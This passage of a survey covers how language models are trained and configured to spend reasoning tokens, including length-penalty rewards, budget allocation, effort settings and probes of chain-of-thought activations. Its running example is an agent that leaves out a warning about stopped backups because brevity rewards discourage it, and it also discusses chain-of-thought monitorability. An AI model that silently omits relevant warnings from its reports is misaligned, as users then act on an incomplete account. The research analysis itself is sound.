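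Deciding how to decide may lead to a regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first her options are sums of money, but they also include ways of deciding on a sum, since she has to choose one. She could deliberate about which of those to use, which adds ways of choosing a way of deciding, and so on. Each level takes more effort to think through than the last and soon adds very little. After a few levels, the description has little to do with any problem that a person with limited time could face, and it isn't clear that the full series has a solution.

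Some theorists have tried to prove that the series settles down at some level, and they count whatever the best procedure at that level produces as rational. Thorstad objects that this gives a single verdict on the action, the deliberation behind it and the choice of how to deliberate, when some of these may be rational and others not. Thorstad proposes assessing each separately. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Their answer is wrong, but there is evidence that they know their quick answer might be wrong, so it is not obvious that they managed their thinking badly.

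That may be right about how to assign criticism, but someone building an agent needs to know what to build. Russell and Subramanian propose choosing the best program for the agent rather than seeking the best deliberation on each occasion. They call an agent bounded optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. The designer does the demanding thinking beforehand, and the agent only runs the result. This fits the earlier conclusion that Thorstad's standard works better for habits than for single inferences.

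Callaway and colleagues show one way to find such a program. The benefit of a computation, including any good use the reasoner makes of it later, is at least the benefit of that single step and at most the benefit of learning everything. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the benefit itself. For the lookup of the folder's code, they are 0 and 10 before costs. The method estimates a computation's value by taking a weighted average of the two bounds and the benefit of learning everything about whatever the computation concerns, then subtracting a multiple of the cost. A program finds good weights in advance by testing them on thousands of simulated decisions.

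On choices among two to five options, the learned policy scored 0.654 after a deduction for computation, compared with 0.660 for the best possible policy and 0.60 for the one-step rule. A policy that always computed as much as it could scored 0.20, so computing too much was a much worse mistake than stopping early. In the tornado scenario, choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds, while running it took between fifteen minutes and a day. Even counting the time spent choosing, the learned policy made better evacuation decisions than a policy that divided simulations evenly among the cities.

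These are toy problems, and Callaway and colleagues assume that the reasoner has an exact model of how its own computations work. They also find that choosing a computation carefully is worthwhile only if the choice takes much less computation than what it chooses. A reasoning model loses this advantage when it deliberates in writing, because a sentence about whether to query the scheduler takes as much computation as any other sentence of the same length, and may take more than the query. Deciding by learned habit adds almost no computation, because the pass through the network that produces the next token also determines whether that token begins a check.

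### Training a language model to weigh the cost

De Sabbata and colleagues were early to try this with language models. They score a chain of thought by how much it helps the model find the correct answer, minus a charge for its length:

reward = log P(answer | question and chain of thought) − log P(answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so the first two terms measure how much the chain of thought raised it. The constant γ, set to 0.1, is the penalty per token. With that value, ten more tokens outweigh their penalty only if they make the correct answer more than about 2.7 times as probable.

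The researchers used 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains of thought per question, and the researchers trained the original model on the chains that scored above the average for their question. They did this with two small models from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the method with STaR, a similar one that keeps every chain that leads to a correct answer, however long it is.

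The smaller model wrote an average of 171 tokens per question, 23 percent fewer than the 223 it wrote after STaR. The larger model wrote 146, 32 percent fewer than its 215 after STaR. Both models also scored slightly higher than with STaR, though the margins of error overlap. Compared with ordinary prompting with worked examples, they wrote 35 and 42 percent fewer tokens and were clearly more accurate.

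It is less clear whether the models learned to use tokens where they matter. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the model could answer it without any reasoning. After training, the 3B model wrote half as much on easy questions as on hard ones, while the 3B model trained with STaR wrote only about a third less. This suggests that the 3B model learned to tell the two apart. The 8B model wrote 36 percent less on easy questions than on hard ones, but so did the 8B model trained with STaR, so it had learned to write less about everything. It also scored 36.4 percent on a separate set of general knowledge questions, against STaR's 40.2. The margins of error just overlap, but it would be rash to conclude that writing less did not reduce accuracy.

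The reward scores a finished chain against the correct answer, while the value of computation estimates beforehand what a step will be worth. Two steps that help only in combination share the credit for the result, so training avoids the one-step rule's bias against them. The model also doesn't estimate anything when it answers a question, since it only follows the habits that the scoring has selected.

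The first two terms measure only the probability of one reference answer, so a step that helps the user in any other way earns no reward and is still penalized for its tokens. This hardly matters for school science. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents by adding a penalty for tool calls to the reward. If the rest of the reward stayed the same and counted only whether the agent had done as asked, the engineer's agent would be penalized for its query and get no credit for saving the tax table. This would make c more accurate but leave L at zero. De Sabbata and colleagues note that the formula allows for a better measure of benefit, but someone has to provide one.

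### One budget for several problems

So far, each token used has counted as a fixed loss. When several problems share one budget, the loss is instead what the token could have contributed to another problem. Suppose a model has 512 tokens for three problems. The first would take all 512, with a 10 percent chance of success. The other two would take 200 each, with a 70 percent chance of success on each. Attempting the first problem yields 0.1 correct answers on average, while attempting the other two yields 1.4. The model should therefore skip the first problem, even though it would be worth attempting if it were the only one.

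*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats dividing a token budget among several problems as a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Each problem is a group of items, and each item is a level of effort, with the tokens it uses as its weight and its expected score as its value. The model can take at most one item from each group. The goal is to find the policy that maximizes the expected total score while keeping the total number of tokens within the budget B. This is harder than the textbook version because the token use and score of an attempt are unknown until it is made, and because the model must answer the problems in order without going back, even though it can see them all at the start.

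They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, in two stages. It first learned to write a label before each solution, predicting whether the solution would take under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more. It also learned a fourth label, for skipping a problem, from problems on which every sampled attempt had failed. In the second stage, the model practiced on tests of three mathematics problems with a budget of 1,024 tokens. It earned a point for a problem only if the answer was correct and the solution's length matched the label.

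The tests used papers that mixed school arithmetic with harder competition problems. These are the average scores out of three when the harder problems tended to come first:

| | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Same model, trained only for correct answers | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Same model, trained with ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
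| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

With 512 tokens, the trained 1.5B model beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and had only a prompt instruction about dividing the budget. Capable models can do very badly when they spend the whole budget on the first problem. Before training, the 1.5B model scored 73 percent lower on these test papers than on the same problems arranged from easy to hard. After training, the gap was 14 percent.

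In the second row, two stages of training for correct answers alone, without labels or any reward for predicting length, produced most of the improvement and did slightly better than ROI-Reasoning at the budget used in training. The labels helped when the budget was cut to a size the model hadn't trained with. Some of the gain also has little to do with how the model divides tokens among problems. On exam papers that mixed the order of difficulty, the trained model still beat the original by 38 percent to 23 percent when both had a much larger budget of 4,096 tokens. The extra tokens didn't help the trained model, which had already scored 38 percent, or 1.13 out of three, with a quarter as many.

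The labels matched the actual length 87 to 92 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can predict how many tokens a problem will need. That may be part of the explanation, but the model writes the label first and earns a point when the solution's length matches it, so it could also learn to fit the length to the label. When the model underestimated the length of a solution, it could run out of tokens before reaching the last problem.

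An exam also gives the model a list of problems, each worth one point in the main experiments. The engineer's agent has to think of its own questions, such as "Does a live job read any of these files?", and skipping that one can lose 200 minutes. Zhao and colleagues note that their labels don't cover tool use or the resources needed for verification. They also note that the model must decide whether to skip a problem before starting it, so it can't use a few tokens to see whether the problem deserves more.

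## How training and settings determine how much a model reasons

The model trained with ROI-Reasoning writes down a forecast of how much reasoning each problem will need. Most reasoning models instead follow habits that nobody explicitly programmed, which they learn from a reward that scores whole attempts. Developers can change these habits by penalizing length in the reward, and customers can adjust them after training with settings. Both methods change how much a model writes but have far less influence on what it writes about.

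### How long reasoning becomes a habit

Rewarding whole attempts encourages useful checks but doesn't remove useless steps. Suppose a model sometimes restates the question before it starts, and this makes no difference to the result. The restatement then appears equally often in good and bad attempts, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel out. Nothing in the training removes the habit unless token use is penalized.

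The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that its model's responses grew much longer during training as the model's results improved. The team had deliberately allowed for this by scoring only the final answer, so that a model that made a mistake, noticed it and recovered would get full credit and learn to recover. A more conventional method would estimate the model's chance of success after each step and penalize any step that lowered it. The team also removed questions that a model could guess correctly within eight tries without reasoning, since bad reasoning could earn full credit on those.

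However, they considered the longest responses wasteful and added a length penalty. In early experiments, the penalty slowed the start of training, so they trained without it first and switched it on later. The model therefore learns many habits first, and the penalty then reduces the ones that don't raise the score.

A length penalty can have a strong effect on questions that the model already answers correctly. Under DeepSeek's formula, sixteen correct attempts without a penalty all have an advantage of zero, so the question doesn't change the model. If a tiny penalty leaves the eight shorter attempts with a reward of 1.00 and the eight longer ones with 0.99, the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The shorter attempts then have an advantage of 1 and the longer ones −1, the same as if eight answers were right and eight were wrong. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026),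 in *Learning When to Think*, warn that this diverts training from hard problems to small savings in length, and they omit the division by the standard deviation. Developers who keep the division may be pushing for brevity much harder than the size of their penalty suggests.

### Three rules for rewarding brevity

The simplest rule is a cut-off. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything after the first L tokens of an attempt and grade what is left:

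reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, and 0 otherwise.

The prompt includes the limit, L. If L is 4,000 tokens, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 300 tokens or 3,900, so the rule discourages only attempts that would exceed the limit. Hou and colleagues then lowered the limit to 3,000 and 2,000 in further rounds of training. On four mathematics tests, the average token use of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 10,355 to 3,574 without a loss of accuracy, though the larger QwQ-32B lost about three percentage points.

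The trained model can still exceed the training limit. After the last round, the 1.5B model wrote an average of 5,631 tokens on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, when the researchers allowed it up to 32,768. One possible reason is that if a problem is too hard to finish within the training limit, every attempt earns zero, so all the advantages are zero and training on that problem doesn't make the model briefer.

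A cut-off works less well on a model that hasn't been trained with one. In one example, such a model had 2,000 tokens for reasoning, used 453 of them to understand the problem, and ran out before it found its mistake. After training, the model used 166 tokens on that stage and got the answer right.

Hou and colleagues also looked at which steps the training removed. They counted typical phrases per thousand tokens in the 1.5B model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. Phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, those that signal a check became slightly rarer, and those that signal calculation became slightly more common. Because the answers were also less than half as long as before, the number of checking phrases per answer fell by more than half. When GPT-4o sorted the steps into stages, reassessing the solution and exploring alternatives took up a smaller share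 of the reasoning than before training.

A second rule lets the customer choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add a sentence such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each question, with a number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their reward is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − actual length|.

A correct answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, and the penalty is the same whether the response is too short or too long. If the target is 2,000 tokens and the model finds the answer in 500, stopping there lowers the reward by 0.45, so the model gets a higher reward by using the remaining tokens. In mathematics, the trained model's average length came within about 3 percent of the target. But it used as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones, which defeats much of the purpose of controlling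 length.

Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version to treat the number as a maximum:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (0.5 + 0.0003 × (target − actual length)), with the second factor kept between 0 and 1.

A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses exactly the limit and 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter. It earns the full point at about 1,667 tokens below the limit, and further cuts gain nothing. This version matched or beat the first while often using far fewer tokens. The South Korean company Naver used both rules to train its own model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver trained it for about 300 steps on exact targets and then about 100 on maximums, with five possible budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

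The Kimi Team's penalty has no fixed limit or target. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. If n is the length of an attempt, and n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts in the group, then

λ = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min).

A correct attempt gets a length term of λ. A wrong attempt gets λ if that is negative and zero otherwise. (If all the attempts are equally long, the term is zero for all of them.) Training multiplies the term by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. Take three correct answers:

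| Length in tokens | Calculation | Length term |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 − 0/1,500 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 − 500/1,500 | 0.167 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 − 1,500/1,500 | −0.5 |

The average term is 0.056, so training makes the first two answers more likely and the third less likely, although all three are equally correct. If the 500-token answer had been wrong, its term would be zero, but it would still count as the shortest and the other two terms would stay the same. A short wrong answer can therefore make a longer correct answer count as long. On a problem the model can't solve, it scores better by giving up early than by trying for longer.

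This pressure doesn't ease as the model's answers get shorter. Once they range from 200 to 400 tokens, a 400-token answer gets −0.5, the same as the 2,000-token answer did before. By contrast, a model that always finishes within ThinkPrune's limit gets no further reward for shortening its answers. Choosing a penalty's strength is also difficult. In *LEASH* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty can't adapt as a model's abilities change, so they adjust theirs during training.

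Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of four to eight billion parameters with each of the three rules. They mainly studied how this affected the chain of thought as evidence about the model, and found that the effect varied with the rule. They also measured length. On tasks such as predicting diabetes from a patient's records, the group-relative penalty shortened the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, by 65 percent, while the cut-off shortened it by 42 percent. This training used only competition mathematics, so the shorter reasoning carried over to quite different tasks.

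### A remark nobody asked for

None of these rules distinguishes a useless sentence from one that the user would want but the grader ignores. Suppose training includes tasks like the engineer's, and the grader checks only whether the agent has picked out the files that nobody has changed for ninety days. One attempt does this in 500 tokens. Another does exactly the same and spends 40 more tokens remarking that "customers_nightly" is seventy-seven days old, so the backups have probably stopped. The second attempt is no less correct, and the engineer would much prefer it. This is what the remark costs:

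| Rule | Loss of reward |
|---|---|
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | none |
| Exact target of 500 | 0.012 |
| Maximum of 1,000 | 0.012 |
| Group-relative, longest attempt 2,000 tokens | 0.027 × the weight |
| Group-relative, longest attempt 540 tokens | 1 × the weight |

Under the group-relative rule, the remark lowers the reward only slightly as long as some other attempt runs to 2,000 tokens. When the other attempts are all brief, the attempt with the remark is the longest and gets the lowest possible length term. This happens more often as the model learns to be concise. An exact target of 540 tokens would favor the remark, but it would favor forty tokens of padding just as much. Because all three rules count the answer as well as the reasoning, the agent loses reward both for working out the warning and for stating it.

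These losses follow from the formulas, but nobody has measured them in training. Attempts vary in length by hundreds of tokens for other reasons, so a loss of 0.012 might take many examples to have any effect (though DeepSeek's formula would magnify it whenever every attempt was correct). Mathematics problems also seldom contain a hazard worth mentioning. The more realistic worry is that a model learns from mathematics to leave out whatever the answer doesn't need, then does the same when it works on a server. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found shorter reasoning outside mathematics, which makes this plausible, but they didn't count warnings. A grader could give credit for the remark about the backups, but only if whoever wrote the grader had thought of backups.

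### Models that choose whether to reason

A penalty on every answer can shorten the reasoning on hard problems that need it. Kassenaar and colleagues instead trained a 1.5B model to begin each response with one of three words, "NoThink", "Short" or "Long". During training, a NoThink response could use 1,024 tokens and a Short one 3,000, while Long had no special limit. If n is the number of tokens after the first word, a correct answer earned

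- NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984ⁿ
- Short: 1.2 × 0.99994ⁿ
- Long: 1

and a wrong answer earned nothing. NoThink pays best up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long after that. An answer that overran its limit counted as wrong, so the model couldn't collect the bonus for NoThink and then reason at length.

Models trained to choose among modes tend to settle on one. If the word that selects one mode earns slightly more reward, the model uses it more often, so training reinforces it more often, until the model hardly ever tries the others. To prevent this, Kassenaar and colleagues forced the model to use all three modes early in training. They also adjusted the advantages to favor modes it used less than a third of the time.

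By the end of training, the model chose NoThink for about 20 percent of its responses, Short for 32 percent and Long for 47 percent. On 500 competition problems that it hadn't trained on, its responses averaged 2,811 tokens, down from 4,796, and its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. The model never saw the problems' difficulty ratings, but it used NoThink mostly for the easiest problems and Long mostly for the hardest. Long was the most accurate mode when the researchers imposed the modes early on, but it became the least accurate once the model was choosing, because the model now used it for the hard problems. On school arithmetic, the model wrote 76 percent fewer tokens than before training, but on AIME problems it wrote only 12 percent fewer.

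An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model settled on one mode within fifty steps, whatever constants the researchers chose. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it failed. Even when it mostly chose Short, it wrote about 1,000 tokens, as many as under Long. A model can learn when to reason at length only from problems where doing so changes the grade. If the grader ignores live jobs and stopped backups, the engineer's task has the same problem as Countdown, because examining the files for longer never improves the score.

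Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, build difficulty into the reward itself. Their model chooses between reasoning first and answering directly. A reference model attempts each training problem several times beforehand. Let s be 0.9 times its success rate and τ its average number of tokens. If the trained model reasons for a total of n tokens and gets the answer right, it earns a bonus proportional to

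exp(−s × n / τ).

A correct direct answer earns the full bonus, as if the length factor were 1, and a wrong answer earns none. For a problem that the reference model always solves, s is 0.9, and halving the reasoning from the reference length raises the factor from 0.41 to 0.64. For a problem that the reference model solves one time in ten, the same saving raises it only from 0.91 to 0.96. The bonus therefore encourages brevity mainly on easy problems.

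The trained 1.5B model reasoned before answering on about 20 percent of attempts at the easiest of five difficulty levels and on over 70 percent at the hardest. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 it reasoned every time, so it saved tokens there only by reasoning more briefly. It used 28 percent fewer tokens on the 2024 problems. But on a set of altered school arithmetic problems, its average output rose from 590 tokens to 1,052, and the extra tokens improved its results. A 7B version used fewer tokens on the problems with mixed difficulty but more on AIME. Shim and colleagues also tested two rival methods that learn when to reason. Thinkless used almost the same number of tokens at every level, and AdaptThink used too few on hard problems.

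The bonus depends on how often a model gives the answer that the grader accepts. By that measure, finding files older than ninety days is very easy, since it only requires comparing dates. The reward in *When2Think* would therefore push hardest for brevity on this task, even though a little more reasoning could prevent the loss of the payroll. A model may learn to recognize difficult problems without learning to recognize risky ones.

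A separate component called a router can also set how much a model reasons. In *Thinking Economically*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a router to sort problems into short, medium and long, and converted each label into an instruction, such as to solve the problem in three to four steps. To make the training examples, they had a powerful model solve each problem in various numbers of steps and treated the correct solution with the fewest steps as ideal, so a step that only confirms a correct answer always counts as unnecessary.

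Routers can also choose between whole models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent each message to either a quick model or a reasoning model. Programmers who use OpenAI's API choose the model themselves. OpenAI suggests GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost.

### What customers can set

The main control at both OpenAI and Anthropic is now a level of effort. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", though each model supports only some of these. Anthropic describes five levels for Claude:

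| Level | How Claude reasons |
|---|---|
| low | as little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks where speed matters |
| medium | moderately, sometimes skipping simple questions |
| high (the default) | almost always, and deeply on complex tasks |
| xhigh | always, deeply and with extended exploration |
| max | always, with no constraint on depth |

At the lower levels, Claude chooses whether to reason, much as the model in *When2Think* does, and the customer only changes how readily it does so. Anthropic recommends using the effort setting to control the depth of reasoning wherever Claude can adapt it. But the setting also trades thoroughness for economy across the whole response, according to Anthropic, so a customer who lowers it to reduce reasoning may also get a less thorough report.

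Customers are losing the option to switch reasoning off in the strongest models. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists GPT-5.1 as doing no reasoning by default. But GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets the effort to "none", and Anthropic always keeps adaptive thinking on in Claude Fable 5.1 and lets programmers control its depth.

OpenAI also has a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work on a request at any effort level. OpenAI charges the usual rate for the extra tokens.

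Another setting determines whether a model still has its earlier reasoning when the next message arrives. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 keep the conversation but drop the reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models keep that reasoning too if the next turn goes to a model of the same family. Suppose that while listing the old files, the agent infers that a live job may need the tax table but leaves this out of its reply. The engineer then writes, "Fine, delete them." Under the older default, the agent no longer has that inference and would have to draw it again.

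Whatever the customer chooses, the model still decides which steps to take, what to check and when it has done enough. It also decides whether to query the scheduler, unless the programmer has restricted its tools. Higher effort lets the agent reason more, which could help it notice the stopped backup, but it could equally spend the extra reasoning comparing the dates a fourth time. The engineer can make a specific check much more likely at any level of effort by writing an instruction such as "Before deleting a file, ask the scheduler whether any job reads it", but only if she thinks of that check beforehand.

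OpenAI advises developers to use "xhigh" only when their own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra time and cost. This is sensible, but the result depends on what the tests measure. For example, if a test scores only whether the right files were deleted, the developer will conclude that the lower setting is just as good.

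## What a model's internal activity shows about which steps matter

If the model put effort where it matters without being told to, the engineer wouldn't have to think of every check herself. The model's network may already contain some of the information it would need to do this. In models' activations, the numbers a network computes at every layer for each token, researchers have found signals that predict which steps an answer depends on and whether an answer is right. There is much less evidence that reasoning models act on these signals.

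### Probes, patching and resampling

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the agent's network represents that a file may be in use. She runs the agent on hundreds of folders, records the activations at each file name, and labels each file by whether a live job reads it. She trains the classifier on most of these examples and tests it on the rest. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain the information, but the agent may not use it. The probe may be detecting only the word "payroll", which any network has to represent to read the file name.

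Patching tests whether activations affect the agent's behavior. The investigator copies some activations from a run on a payroll file into a run on a file with a dull name, changes nothing else, and checks whether the agent queries the scheduler more often. Steering is similar, except that the investigator adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations instead of replacing them with activations from another run.

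Resampling uses only the text to estimate how much a sentence in a chain of thought matters. A researcher has the model continue the chain a hundred times from just before the sentence and a hundred times from just after it. If the model queries a scheduler in 10 of the continuations without the sentence and 60 of those with it, the sentence has a large effect on whether the model makes that query.

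A probe can show that information is present in a model's internal activity, but not that the model uses it to allocate effort. To show that, researchers have to remove the information and see whether the model's choices change. Patching can show that changing the information changes the choices. But a patch may work by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself, so a successful patch doesn't prove that the model normally makes its choices that way.

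### Sentences that change the outcome

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one right and one wrong chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence they generated 100 continuations and computed

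importance = D(answers when the model writes something else ‖ answers when it writes this sentence).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. The comparison includes only replacements that differ in meaning from the original sentence, because swapping a sentence for a paraphrase reveals little about whether the sentence mattered.

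Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step were more important by this measure than calculations and recalled facts. An older method gives a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, and then calculations shift the answer most. Both results can be right. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and the model begins with the idea that each of the five digits takes four. Multiplying five by four changes what the model would answer if interrupted, but once it has adopted that idea it will almost certainly do the multiplication. (The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three.)

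Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by its advantage, which is the chance that the model reaches its final answer after writing the step minus the chance before. (DeepSeek's advantage applies to a whole attempt.) They estimated each chance from 50 continuations and found that few steps change it by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect. Later it wrote a similar-looking check, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but were far less accurate than the noise in the estimates would allow. Training a model to judge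 importance helped a lot on chains that ended in a wrong answer but only a little on the others.

Resampling finds the points where the outcome is still open, which may not be the steps the answer needs. A step that the model always writes has an advantage of zero, even if the model can't reach the answer without it. Du and colleagues seem to overlook this when they explain why reasoning helps. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, turning on reasoning mode raised the share of responses that were already likely to succeed at the first step from 24 to 61 percent, and they infer that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated the chance of success by letting the model reason to the end. A model that always finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by three divisions has a high chance of success before the first division but still has to do all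 three.

Resampling also takes a lot of computation, as *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes in proposing a way to trace how one step influences another. Analyzing one chain takes about 30 million tokens if each of its 144 sentences gets 100 continuations half as long as the average chain. A sentence that resampling removes may also reappear a few lines later, and *Thought Branches* (2025) measures this resilience by resampling repeatedly.

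### Steps an answer can do without

Deleting steps comes closer to testing whether an answer needs them. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five open reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only reasoning chains that reached the right answer, on problems that the model got wrong at least four times in five without reasoning. They removed sentences that gave the answer away, then kept the shortest opening part of each chain from which the model could already answer. This part averaged between 34 and 64 percent of the chain. For the smallest model, 726 of the 4,886 problems in the larger set remained after this filtering.

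Within that stretch they looked for a small set of steps that passed two tests:

- *Sufficiency.* Given only these steps and a phrase such as "So the answer is", the model answers correctly at least four times in five.
- *Attainability.* The shortened text is one that the model could plausibly have written. They required a score of at least 0.8 on

attainability = 1 − (PPL(steps) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)).

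PPL stands for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. If the full chain has a perplexity of 2 and the bare answer has 12, a shortened chain at 3.5 scores 0.85 and passes, while one at 5 scores 0.7 and fails. Without this test, a single sentence stating the answer would count as complete reasoning.

A stretch of fifty steps has about 10^15 subsets, too many to try. So Nikankin and colleagues first estimated how strongly each step influences later ones, by calculating how much a small change to the step's input would alter the probabilities of the later steps' tokens. Working back from the last step, they dropped the steps with little direct or indirect influence and labeled them removable. They then went through the remaining steps one at a time, least influential first, and deleted each one if the rest still passed both tests without it. They labeled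 the steps that remained essential. They didn't label the steps deleted in this second round, because their importance was in between.

On average, 24 to 39 percent of the steps were removable and 17 to 30 percent were essential, depending on the model and the problem set. The unlabeled steps were eventually removed too, so the model could do without 70 to 83 percent of the steps.

The next task was to predict the labels from activations. The probe took the activations at a step's tokens, averaged over the tokens, from every layer. Half of the test steps were essential, so guessing would score 50 percent. These are the results on the larger problem set:

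| Model | Removable | Essential | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy without the earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.6% | 22.3% | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 27.3% | 24.4% | 80.6% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 28.1% | 23.4% | 82.5% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 30.6% | 25.4% | 82.5% | 72.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 36.4% | 20.1% | 81.6% | 70.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 60 percent when it read the whole chain and judged each step. A step's wording doesn't reliably show whether the step matters. "Let's analyze" could be removed from one chain, but "Let's compute vectors" was essential in another.

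The labels came partly from calculations inside the same network, so the probe might only have learned to reproduce those calculations. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues made new labels by deleting steps in random order. Probes still predicted the new labels with 75 to 83 percent accuracy, so their success doesn't depend on those calculations. These accuracies may be slightly too high, because the researchers divided steps rather than problems between training and testing and reported the best of thirty rounds of training.

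The probe reads activations at the step's own tokens, so this experiment can't show that the signal exists before the model writes the step. The probe can be read before the model writes the later steps that depend on this one. It could help a developer decide which finished steps to keep in the text, but not which step the model should write next.

The activations probably don't contain information that the text lacks, either. When a different model read the same chain, a probe on that model's activations predicted the labels about as well. The second model had only the text to go on, so the text must contain the information, even though Gemini, which had no training on the labels, couldn't extract it. The second model also didn't write the chain, so its activations can't reflect its own plan for it. Nikankin and colleagues interpret the result differently, as a sign that models share a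 notion of importance.

"Important" here means needed to reach the answer in the answer key. Nikankin and colleagues removed everything after the point where the model could first answer, including checks, because they considered it trivially removable. By the same standard, the agent's remark about the stopped backup would be removable.

### Right answers and confident steps

If a model's activations indicate that it already has the right answer, it could stop reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" so that each piece contained an intermediate answer. They trained probes on the activations at the end of each piece to predict whether that answer was correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the probe ranked a random right answer above a random wrong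 one 84 percent of the time. Its predicted probabilities were also close to the actual rates of correct answers. Probes didn't transfer well to other subjects. One trained on school arithmetic scored 56 percent on logic puzzles, where guessing scores 50. However, even a probe trained on those puzzles scored only 67.

A probe may be able to predict whether an intermediate answer will be right before the model reaches it. A tenth of the way into a piece of reasoning, the probe's predictions were roughly 65 percent accurate, compared with 79 percent at the end. However, about 77 percent of this model's intermediate answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have been more accurate than the early probe. Zhang and colleagues weighted the training to keep the probe from simply doing that, and this weighting lowers its accuracy. I would not rely much on the early figure.

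The probe is more convincing as a way to decide when to stop reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated at least 85 percent likely to be right, the model wrote 24 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, it wrote 19 percent fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was about five percentage points less accurate than using the probe at a similar length.

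The experiment supports the claim that models carry information about correctness but don't fully use it. Zhang and colleagues go slightly further and conclude that models fail to use it, but that information may still affect when they stop. If training included no length penalty, it isn't surprising that the models don't stop sooner.

A simpler signal is how sure the model is of its next token. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, measure this as

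self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if all four are equally likely and about 2.08 if one has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. The score for a step is the average over its tokens.

One study tested five small models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which write out steps when prompted but are not reasoning models. On 500 competition problems, chains that ended in a right answer had higher self-certainty than wrong ones from the earliest steps. Wrong chains often ran to the length limit while their certainty fell. Part of this gap may only reflect difficulty, because models are both more certain and more often right on easy problems.

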